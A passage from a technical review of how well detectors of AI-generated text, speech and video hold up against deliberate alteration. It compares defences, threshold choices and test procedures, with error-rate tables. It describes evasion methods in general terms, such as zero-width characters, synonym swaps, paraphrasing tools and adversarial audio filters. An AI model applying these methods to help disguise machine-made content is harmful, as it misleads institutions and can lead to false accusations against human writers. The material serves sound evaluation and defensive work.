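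The benefit is limited to those two edits, and detection of paraphrased text stays between 75.9% and 90.4% in every configuration tested. Cleaning text while the detector is in use does not appear to harm performance on text that doesn't need it. On HC3 Plus and MAGE, which contain no such characters, it left the AUROC unchanged to four decimal places.

RAID's scoring system uses the test's own human texts to set a threshold for each kind of writing, so the TPRs in the table do not come from a threshold fixed in advance. Each row also comes from a single training run, and runs of the same configuration have differed by more than ten points, so only the drop to 79.5% is clearly too large to be chance.

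A more drastic approach is to rewrite the whole input. An attacker can tailor a document to a detector but can't control how a paraphraser will reword it, so Shill and Nandi scored five paraphrases of each document instead of the document itself. In their test on 100 human and 100 AI documents, paraphrasing removed much of the evidence about who wrote them. The gap between the two classes' average Fast-DetectGPT scores shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81. When the attacker had already paraphrased the AI documents, the AUROC fell further, from 0.96 to 0.77.

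Adversarial noise in speech mixes with the rest of the waveform, so it can't simply be deleted like a zero-width space in text. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) therefore rebuilds each recording with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise in steps, before a fixed detector scores it. The paper requires the rebuilding to keep the traces of synthesis in fakes and to leave genuine speech looking genuine. Both are hard to guarantee, since a generative model may smooth away the traces in a fake or add new ones to a real voice. The paper's threat model assumes that attackers alter only fakes, so genuine speech is rebuilt even though it is never attacked.

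### Training on perturbed examples

*Adversarial training* adds attacked items, correctly labelled, to a detector's training data. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for text with GREATER, a system that trains an attacker and a detector together. The attacker has access only to the detector's outputs, so it uses an open language model to estimate which words matter most to the verdict. It replaces those words in order of importance, keeping the part of speech, until the verdict changes. Then it restores every original word it can without reversing the change. The detector learns from both the original and the altered text. Because the attacker and detector improve together, the detector trains on easy attacks first and harder ones later.

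On average, 5.53% of attempts succeeded against the trained detector across 16 kinds of attack. The rate was 0.67 percentage points higher for the best of ten rival defences. An attempt counted as successful if the detector misclassified an AI text, so the rate reflects the detector's decisions and not just how it ranks texts.

GREATER's attacker never edits human text, on the grounds that human text is trustworthy and nobody has a reason to change its verdict. This leaves out honest editing and attempts to frame a writer for using AI. All the altered texts in GREATER's training are AI-generated, so the detector could resist attacks by treating odd word choices as a sign of AI. That would raise the false positive rate on edited human text, and an attack success rate measured only on AI text would not show the increase.

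Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, attacked both classes of speech. They found that a detector called RawNet3 depended heavily on high frequencies, which an attacker can alter without listeners noticing. Their method, *frequency-selective adversarial training* (F-SAT), concentrates on this weakness. It measures how strong each frequency is at each moment, changes the values between 4 and 8 kHz in the direction that most increases the detector's error, and converts the result back to sound. The detector then minimises

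$$L = L_{\mathrm{clean}} + 0.1\,L_{\mathrm{attacked}},$$

where each $L$ measures its errors on one version of the recordings. The lower frequencies stay intact, so the detector can keep using the evidence there.

The researchers tested each version of the detector at a decision boundary of 0.5, against an attacker who had its weights. The table shows the resulting accuracies as error rates. "Random changes" are 24 kinds of ordinary distortion, such as noise and filtering, applied during training.

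| Training | Clean: FPR / FNR | Waveform attack: FPR / FNR | Frequency attack: FPR / FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 3.9% / 24.1% | 2.1% / 96.5% | 19.6% / 91.7% |
| With random changes | 2.4% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 33.9% | 37.0% / 42.7% |
| Random changes and waveform attacks | 5.3% / 17.5% | 12.9% / 87.6% | 33.5% / 84.8% |
| Random changes and F-SAT | 2.5% / 3.6% | 9.8% / 12.0% | 6.7% / 8.5% |

F-SAT lowers both error rates under attack and hardly changes the clean FPR. Most of the improvement on clean fakes comes from the random changes, though F-SAT adds a little. Ordinary adversarial training on the waveform does worse than random changes alone on both clean and attacked fakes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform attacks disrupt too many useful features at once.

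The attacks in the table take two gradient steps. With five steps on the waveform, the F-SAT detector's FPR rises to 33% and its FNR to 19%. Taking five steps across all frequencies raises them to 36% and 31%. But if the attacker stays between 4 and 8 kHz, the rates are 4% and 7%, so the training mainly protects the band it covers. Attacks prepared on a different detector barely worked.

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) also restricts its training perturbations to 4–8 kHz and tests an attacker who knows this. Its detector's EER under attack is 7.93%, compared with 22.10% for the baseline. This is encouraging, but both EERs use thresholds refitted after the attack.

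The same problem affects the best-controlled study of adversarial filters, *Training speech deepfake detectors against worst-case filters* (Alavi, 2026). Alavi trained a detector combining XLS-R and AASIST against eight filters that kept adapting to fool it. Four filters learned to make fake speech pass as genuine, and the other four learned to do the reverse. Alavi applied every filter to both classes so that the detector could not use the presence of a filter as a clue to the label, a shortcut that GREATER's training data leave open.

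Alavi then gave a Malafide attacker the retrained detector's weights and had it design a new filter, applied only to fakes. On ASVspoof 2019, the retrained detector's EER under attack was 6.9%, compared with 14.0% for the standard detector, but its clean EER was 2.6%, compared with 0.5%. Suppose each detector keeps its clean EER threshold. By the earlier rule for attacks that alter only fakes, the standard detector then misses at least 14.0% of filtered fakes with an FPR of 0.5%, and the retrained one misses at least 6.9% with an FPR of 2.6%. Because these miss rates are lower limits, they don't show which detector misses fewer fakes at its own fixed threshold. The retrained detector also rejects about five times as many genuine callers.

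Training against one attack can also weaken a detector against another. On the In-the-Wild dataset, the standard detector had an equal error rate of 37.2% under the Malafide attack. Training against weaker filters reduced this to 27.8%, but training against additive noise raised it to 44.9%.

Some of the benefit may be available without adversarial training. On ASVspoof 5 development data, Alavi tested the standard detector on clean and attacked speech from voice-cloning systems absent from its training data, and used the results to choose when to stop training. Stopping at the best point, which usually came early, cut the EER under attack from 47.4% to 18.3%. Under the same rule, the filter-trained detector reached 19.5%, and its EER on clean speech was twice the standard detector's. The comparison covers only three training runs of each detector, but it suggests that overtraining caused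 much of the standard detector's weakness.

### Changing what the detector scores

A detector can also treat the alteration as evidence. Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, describe a method called PIFE (Perturbation-Invariant Feature Engineering). It converts a text to a normalised form and measures how far the original departs from it, using the number of character edits, the overlap in vocabulary and the similarity in meaning, among other things. A classifier based on the encoder ModernBERT receives these measurements along with the original text. The table compares PIFE with the same encoder after ordinary adversarial training, using a mixture of attacks at each level:

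| Attacks | TPR at 1% FPR, adversarial training | TPR at 1% FPR, PIFE |
|---|---|---|
| On characters | 59.3% | 91.2% |
| On words | 53.3% | 88.7% |
| On sentences | 48.8% | 82.6% |

These differences are large, but the 1% FPR is very imprecise. The collection has only 1,087 human texts and the test set is a tenth of it, so a 1% FPR means flagging about one human text out of 109. By the earlier formula for sampling error, a threshold chosen that way has a true FPR between 0.2% and 5.0%. The paper gives a TPR at exactly 1% FPR for every attack, which suggests the researchers chose each threshold using the test results.

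The result on sentences is also hard to explain. When Shill and Nandi cleaned paraphrased documents, the text stayed the same, because a paraphrase is already ordinary text, so a detector that measures the effect of cleaning should detect little. PIFE's normalisation may do more than theirs, but Teja and colleagues do not explain which part of it responds to a paraphrase.

PIFE could also mistake honest writers' work for AI text. The data for ordinary adversarial training included altered AI texts but no altered human ones. If PIFE learned from the same mixture, any departure from the normalised form would count as a sign of AI, and a human text could be flagged because it contained a few pasted invisible characters. Teja and colleagues write that they attacked the whole collection for testing, which would include human texts, but they report the TPR at a 1% FPR, which holds the FPR fixed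 and so cannot show a rise in false positives. They leave to future work attacks designed to keep PIFE's measurements small.

*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* makes a simpler change. Many text detectors average a score over all tokens, so a few extreme tokens can outweigh the rest. The remedy is *clipping*, which raises every token score $\phi_i$ below a floor $a$ to the floor before averaging over the $L$ tokens:

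$$T = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\max(\phi_i,\, a).$$

Suppose an AI text has 100 tokens that each score 1, and the threshold is 0.5. If someone replaces five of them with words that score −15, the average drops to 0.20 and the text escapes detection. If token scores have a floor of −2, the average only drops to 0.85. The floor also raises the lowest scores in human text, so the clipped detector needs its own threshold. The researchers set one for a 5% false positive rate on separate human texts and did not change it afterwards.

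They then replaced parts of AI texts with human writing. The table gives the average TPR over three collections and three language models:

| Detector | Unaltered: original → clipped | 20% replaced at random: original → clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 62.6% → 59.7% | 9.2% → 16.8% |
| Token rank | 70.7% → 65.4% | 0.1% → 21.5% |
| Entropy gap | 91.6% → 87.5% | 61.5% → 84.6% |
| Binoculars | 92.0% → 92.5% | 58.8% → 85.7% |

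Five of the seven detectors tested became somewhat worse at catching unaltered AI text, because clipping also discards real evidence of human authorship. Binoculars gained 27 points on the mixed texts, and its measured false positive rate stayed below the 5% target (4.5% before clipping and 4.8% after).

The gains were much smaller for RAID's edits. Clipping raised the TPR of Binoculars by 0.4 points when the edit changed capital letters and left it unchanged when the edit paraphrased the text. The researchers also tuned a separate floor for each edit, which an operator can't do without knowing how someone altered the text. They altered only AI texts. A floor limits evidence that a person wrote the text, so it would not protect a human writer from an edit that raises scores, as zero-width spaces do with log-likelihood.

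The paper also proves that no scoring method can withstand unlimited editing. Suppose that, in any context, a language model is at most $R$ times as likely to produce a given token as some particular human writer. If an attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the tokens and

$$\varepsilon \ge 1 - \frac{1}{R},$$

the attacker can make the text follow exactly that writer's distribution. The model's remaining tokens never use any word more often than the writer would, so the attacker only has to fill in the difference. With $R = 2$, controlling half of the tokens is enough. Below this limit, a test exists that makes both error rates vanish as texts get longer, even if the attacker adapts to everything written so far. But using it requires knowing the range of human writers' word probabilities and the share of altered tokens, which operators generally don't.

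### Estimating how often a verdict changes

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) presents PV-VASM, a method that leaves the detector's scores as they are and estimates an upper limit on the probability that a change to a recording reverses the verdict. The method starts with a recording that the detector classifies correctly and a change with random settings, such as background noise at a random level.

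For a genuine recording, let $s$ be the detector's estimated probability, after the change, that a machine made it. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector fails when $s > 0.5$. The quantity $e^{\lambda(s-0.5)}$ is always positive and exceeds 1 in every failure, so for any $\lambda > 0$,

$$P(s > 0.5) \le \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\lambda(s-0.5)}\right].$$

Nobody knows the average on the right, so PV-VASM estimates it from $n$ randomly altered copies and repeats this $k$ times. It takes the largest of the $k$ estimates and divides it by 0.9 for safety. The probability that the result is still too low is at most

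$$\left(1 + \frac{0.01\,n}{c^2}\right)^{-k},$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of $e^{\lambda(s-0.5)}$ divided by its mean. For fakes, the same calculation works with the sign of $\lambda$ reversed.

Kushnir and colleagues applied this to 300 recordings from ASVspoof 5, half of them genuine, and a detector combining wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST. The table gives the share of recordings for which PV-VASM put the probability of a reversed verdict below 1%:

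| Random change | Share of recordings |
|---|---|
| Frequencies above 2.5–3 kHz removed | 99.0% |
| Volume changed by up to 10 dB | 98.7% |
| Frequencies below 0.5–1 kHz removed | 87.3% |
| Pitch shifted by up to six semitones | 61.3% |
| Background noise 15–30 dB below the speech | 38.7% |
| Room reverberation | 8.7% |

A low share doesn't necessarily mean the detector is fragile, because the method also withholds a guarantee when its estimate is too uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that these two causes are hard to tell apart. The figures also combine genuine and spoofed recordings, so they don't show whether a change would mainly raise the FPR or the FNR.

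The strictest guarantees deserve some doubt. PV-VASM estimates $c$ from the same altered copies, using an approximation designed for normally distributed data. If failures are rare, the copies may contain none, and the estimate of $c$ will be too small. For example, if a change reverses the verdict once in 20,000 draws on average, there is a 37% chance that 20,000 copies will include no failure. Yet PV-VASM uses 20,000 copies to certify failure rates below 1 in 100,000, with a claimed one-in-a-million chance of error. Without assumptions about how the scores vary, 20,000 copies with no failures support only a rate below about 0.07% at that level of confidence. The 1% limit in the table is much easier to defend.

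Attackers also choose their settings deliberately. The audit of AASIST showed that a detector can withstand random noise and still fail against noise of the same energy designed to fool it, so a guarantee against random noise would offer very little protection against an attacker with access to the detector.

PV-VASM may be more useful for checking a detector against a new speech synthesiser. It draws random texts and settings for the synthesiser and calculates an upper limit on the share of its output that passes as genuine, which is an FNR at a fixed threshold. The limit was 14% for Vosk, 33% for ElevenLabs and 52% for CosyVoice. After further training on a tenth of the samples from each system, the limits fell to 7%, 20% and 27%. An operator who uses a different threshold could replace the 0.5 in the calculation with their own.

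## How should a detector with a fixed threshold be tested?

Researchers disagree about whether a robustness test should use a threshold. Some report only threshold-free measures, some refit the threshold for each condition, and others insist on setting it in advance. These approaches measure different things, so a good test combines them.

### What each measure can reveal

Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) attacked 4,800 real and 19,200 AI-made images for *RAID*, an image benchmark that shares its name with the text benchmark of Dugan and colleagues. For open detectors under attack, they report only the AUROC and its relative drop. They leave out accuracy because it depends on a threshold that nobody had calibrated for their images. That is a good reason to distrust the default threshold, but they could have used half of their clean real images to calibrate a new one for a 1% FPR, with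 a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

A low AUROC does reveal something about every threshold. If an AI-made item scores above the threshold and a genuine one below it, the detector has ranked that pair correctly, so

$$\mathrm{TPR} \times (1-\mathrm{FPR}) \le \mathrm{AUROC}.$$

One attack lowered an image detector's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.13. At any threshold that flagged 5% of the attacked real images, the detector could catch at most 14% of the attacked AI-made ones. A high AUROC does not guarantee that a detector will perform well at its fixed threshold, because that threshold may be too high or too low.

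*DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) reports the AUROC and the F1 score, which combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct. According to Shill and Nandi, Wu, Zhan and colleagues choose the threshold for each condition by maximising the Youden statistic on the test data. The resulting F1 applies to an operator who has labelled examples of every new condition and recalibrates each time. It can't show how far the FPR would rise for an operator who doesn't recalibrate.

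One *DetectRL* experiment added misspellings and word swaps to the human texts only. Because the AI texts hadn't changed, the TPR at a frozen threshold would have stayed the same. The average AUROC of the detectors that need no training still rose from 0.78 to 0.88, and Wu and colleagues suggest that such perturbations could improve detection. With a threshold set for a 1% FPR, the only possible improvement was to remove that 1% of false positives.

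Another experiment in *DetectRL* shows that refitting a threshold can hide a large drop in performance. The researchers fitted detectors on text from one language model and tested them on text from another. Fast-DetectGPT has nothing to train, so only its threshold can have carried over. On GPT-3.5 text, its F1 was 59.6% with a threshold fitted to GPT-3.5 and 0.2% with one fitted to Claude. Fast-DetectGPT tended to score Claude's text lower than human text, so the threshold fitted to Claude flagged almost nothing.

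Zhou and Wang recommend reporting the error rates at a threshold carried over from the training domain, alongside the EER. The actDCF that Wang and colleagues report for ASVspoof 5 serves the same purpose. These measures reflect the errors a deployer would see, but on their own they can't be used to tell whether those errors come from poor ranking or a misplaced threshold. They also cover only one operating point, and deployers who weigh false alarms and misses differently would choose another.

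### A test procedure

A test should begin with separate calibration and test data, because a threshold tuned on the test items makes the detector look better than it is. In the test of Binoculars by Shill and Nandi, a single threshold, set on half of the clean human documents, produced all three of these rates:

| Documents | Flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean human, held out | 6 of 720 | 0.8% |
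| Clean AI | 531 of 720 | 74% |
| Human with zero-width characters | 886 of 1,440 | 62% |

Since the threshold and the detector stayed the same, the edit must have caused the rise in false positives. The last row includes altered copies of the calibration documents. A stricter test would alter only the held-out half, although the difference here is probably negligible.

The tester also needs error rates on the test collection before any attack. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested video detectors on political footage, using thresholds set for a 5% FPR on general video. Published detectors flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of real political clips before any attack. A tester who assumed the rate was still 5% would blame the attack for the extra errors.

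A test report should give the FPR and FNR separately, since a weighted sum or an average can stay the same while one rate rises and the other falls. It should also give the result with a refitted threshold, which shows how much of the increase in error a better threshold could remove. The refitted result also helps catch mistakes, because rescaling scores without changing their order cannot improve the EER. Zhou and Wang therefore treat any such improvement as a sign of a programming error or leaked labels.

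Overall rates can still hide failures in particular groups. Shill and Nandi recommend reporting results separately by text length and stating which language models wrote the AI texts. Perrone and Romano also recommend reporting results for each subject area and for the relevant groups of human writers, and including revised human text wherever the detector will be used on it.

The tester should perturb both genuine and AI-made items, but not always in the same way. A codec or a grammar checker treats both alike, so the tester should apply it to both. An attacker may want AI-made items to pass as genuine or genuine items to be flagged as AI-made, and the tester should report results for each aim separately. Eddoubi and colleagues attack both classes at once, which can drive the AUROC to zero. Their result applies when one attacker disguises every fake image and another makes every genuine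 image look fake, which few operators face.

*CivicBench* tests separately whether attacks make detectors flag real clips and whether they make detectors miss AI-made ones. Changing pixels by at most one step on the 0–255 scale made four published detectors flag nearly every real clip. The paper's own detector, Tau-Anchor, was trained on attacked clips, both real and AI-made. Under changes of up to two steps, its false positive rate rose from 8% to 14%, and it still flagged 67% of attacked AI-made clips.

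Random noise of equal size serves as a control, showing whether the harm comes from the attack's design or from any disturbance that large. In the image benchmark, Gaussian noise lowered the AUROC by 10–16% of its clean value, compared with 65–87% for the attack. Eddoubi and colleagues gave the noise and the attack the same maximum change per pixel, but this does not guarantee equal energy. Their clipped noise has only about half the energy of a perturbation that uses the full allowance at every pixel. For audio, matching the energy, as the AASIST audit did, is a fairer comparison.

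Text has no direct equivalent of noise, but a tester can replace the same number of words at random, using the same list of synonyms as the attack. If random replacements reduce the detector's accuracy as much as the attack's do, ordinary editing could cause the same errors.

Finally, every rate needs a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in the threshold. Shill and Nandi use a *bootstrap*, in which they redraw their documents at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recompute the threshold and the error rates each time. The threshold still counts as fixed because only clean human texts determine it.

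Log-likelihood's FPR on text with zero-width characters is 98%, with a 95% interval from 87% to 100%. With a known threshold, a sample of 1,440 documents would give an interval of less than one point either way, so most of the uncertainty probably comes from the threshold. An operator testing a threshold already in use should hold it fixed in the bootstrap, since the aim is to measure how that particular threshold performs.

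### Attacks aimed at the threshold

An attack designed for a threshold of 0.5 can give misleading results if the detector uses another one. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, avoid this by attacking a *threshold-adjusted margin*. If $p(x)$ is the detector's estimated probability that an image is fake and $\tau$ is its threshold, the margin is

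$$m(x) = \log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} - \log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

The detector flags the image when $m(x)$ is zero or more, so an attack succeeds by making it negative. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. An attack that stops once $p(x)$ falls to 0.49 leaves a margin of 2.2, and the detector still flags the image. The tester would wrongly conclude that the detector had resisted the attack, when the attack had stopped too early. With a threshold of 0.9, the same attack would change the image more than necessary and could make the required perturbation look larger than it is.

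Mamede and colleagues trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces and set each threshold on separate validation images. They then attacked 2,000 fakes using each detector in turn and tested the altered images on the other detectors. Their *attack success rate* is the share of initially flagged fakes that pass after the attack. The image *RAID* uses the same term for the relative drop in AUROC, so the two figures aren't comparable.

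The attacks' success depended heavily on the choice of practice detector. One attack method succeeded 7% of the time and the other 20%, averaged over all practice detectors. The rate was 64% when the researchers took the most successful altered copy of each image, even though they excluded practice detectors that shared the target's architecture or its full set of training fakes.

The higher figure applies to an attacker who can find out which copy works. For each image, the researchers had 60 to 80 copies to choose from, depending on the target. An attacker could do the same by uploading repeatedly and seeing the verdicts, but not with a single attempt. Testers should therefore state how many attempts they allow.

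Cakiroglu and colleagues estimate the effect of stronger attacks by measuring an attack's *reach*, the furthest it can move a clip's score towards the wrong verdict. A clip keeps its verdict if its score is further from the threshold than the reach. In *CivicBench*, the reach grew almost in proportion to the permitted pixel change, so results from a one-step attack predicted the share of verdicts that would change at four steps to within 11 percentage points. The reach does not depend on the threshold, so a tester could reuse the measurements to compare several thresholds.

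A measured reach is only a lower bound, because a better attack might move the score further. Some video detectors read the motion information that a codec stores, and they can look robust because gradients do not pass through the codec. An attack that searched through the codec's actual output defeated them. A tester who sees a gradient-based attack fail should try at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

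### How many flags are correct?

Someone who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, and neither the FPR nor the TPR answers that. It also depends on $\pi$, the share of items that are AI-made:

$$P(\mathrm{AI} \mid \mathrm{flag}) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 texts, of which 5%, or 500, are AI-made. The table uses the rates for Binoculars, with its clean FPR rounded to 1%:

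| Situation | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 370 | 95 | 80% |
| Synonyms swapped in all AI texts | 150 | 95 | 61% |
| Zero-width characters in 5% of human texts | 370 | 385 | 49% |
| Zero-width characters in all human texts | at most 500 | 5,890 | at most 8% |

Even without alterations, when the detector flags only one human text in a hundred, one flag in five is wrong. In the last row, the FPR is 62%, and more than nine flags in ten would be wrong even if the detector caught every AI text. That case is extreme, but about half of the flags are wrong when only one human text in twenty contains dense zero-width characters.

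The reliability of a flag depends just as much on the share of texts that are AI-made. With the clean error rates, 99% of flags are correct if half of the texts are AI-made, but only 43% are correct if 1% are AI-made. A laboratory test with equal numbers of human and AI texts can therefore greatly overstate how reliable flags will be where AI-made texts are rare.

A pass is also weaker evidence that a text is human-written after an attack. If the AI texts are unaltered, 1.4% of the texts that pass are AI-made. If every AI text has had synonyms swapped, the share rises to 3.6%, not much below the 5% that the publisher started with.

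### Policy caps

An institution can start by choosing the maximum FPR it will tolerate, which Jabarian and Imas (2025) call a *policy cap* in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap on the relevant sample and compares how many AI texts the detectors miss. The cap means the same thing for every detector, whereas a score of 0.8 may mean quite different things in detectors from different companies.

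Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one open detector on 1,992 human passages and matching AI texts. GPTZero had a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.71% at every tested threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so meeting an FPR cap of 0.5% would require a threshold above that range. Pangram met the 0.5% cap with little loss of detection. Under the strictest cap, 0.01%, it missed about 1% of texts from most of the language models.

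The sample of 1,992 human passages is far too small to verify that strictest cap. At this sample size, a cap of 0.01% permits no false positives, and a detector that produces none could still have a true FPR of up to about 0.15%. The researchers also appear to have set the thresholds and checked the caps on the same passages.

Chicago Booth's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes the cap on the FPR as the maximum acceptable rate of false accusations, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of accusations that are false. In the publisher's case, a 1% cap makes 20% of accusations false. Reducing that share to 5% with the same TPR would require a cap of about 0.2%. In practice, the cap would have to be lower still, because a stricter threshold also catches fewer AI texts.

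A cap on the false positive rate (FPR) that is checked only on clean text does not limit false positives on altered text. At the rates measured for Binoculars, the overall FPR stays within a 1% cap only if fewer than about three in a thousand human-written texts contain dense zero-width characters.

Jabarian and Imas tested alterations only on AI text. They ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to evade detection, and reported only the false negative rate (FNR), reasoning that evasion is the tool's purpose. Pangram's FNR stayed low, while GPTZero's rose to around 50% or more in most cases. The study does not measure how often the detectors would flag human writing altered in the same way, though a person who fears a false accusation might run their own essay through such a tool.

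An institution can apply the cap separately to each alteration it expects in human text. It would find the threshold that meets the cap for unaltered text and for each alteration, then use the strictest. This protects more writers but lets more AI text through, so it is better to remove invisible characters first and check the cap on the cleaned text. Jabarian and Imas also call for routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks, so that operators can reset their thresholds as writing tools change. Those audits would need fresh samples of altered human text as well as output from new language models.
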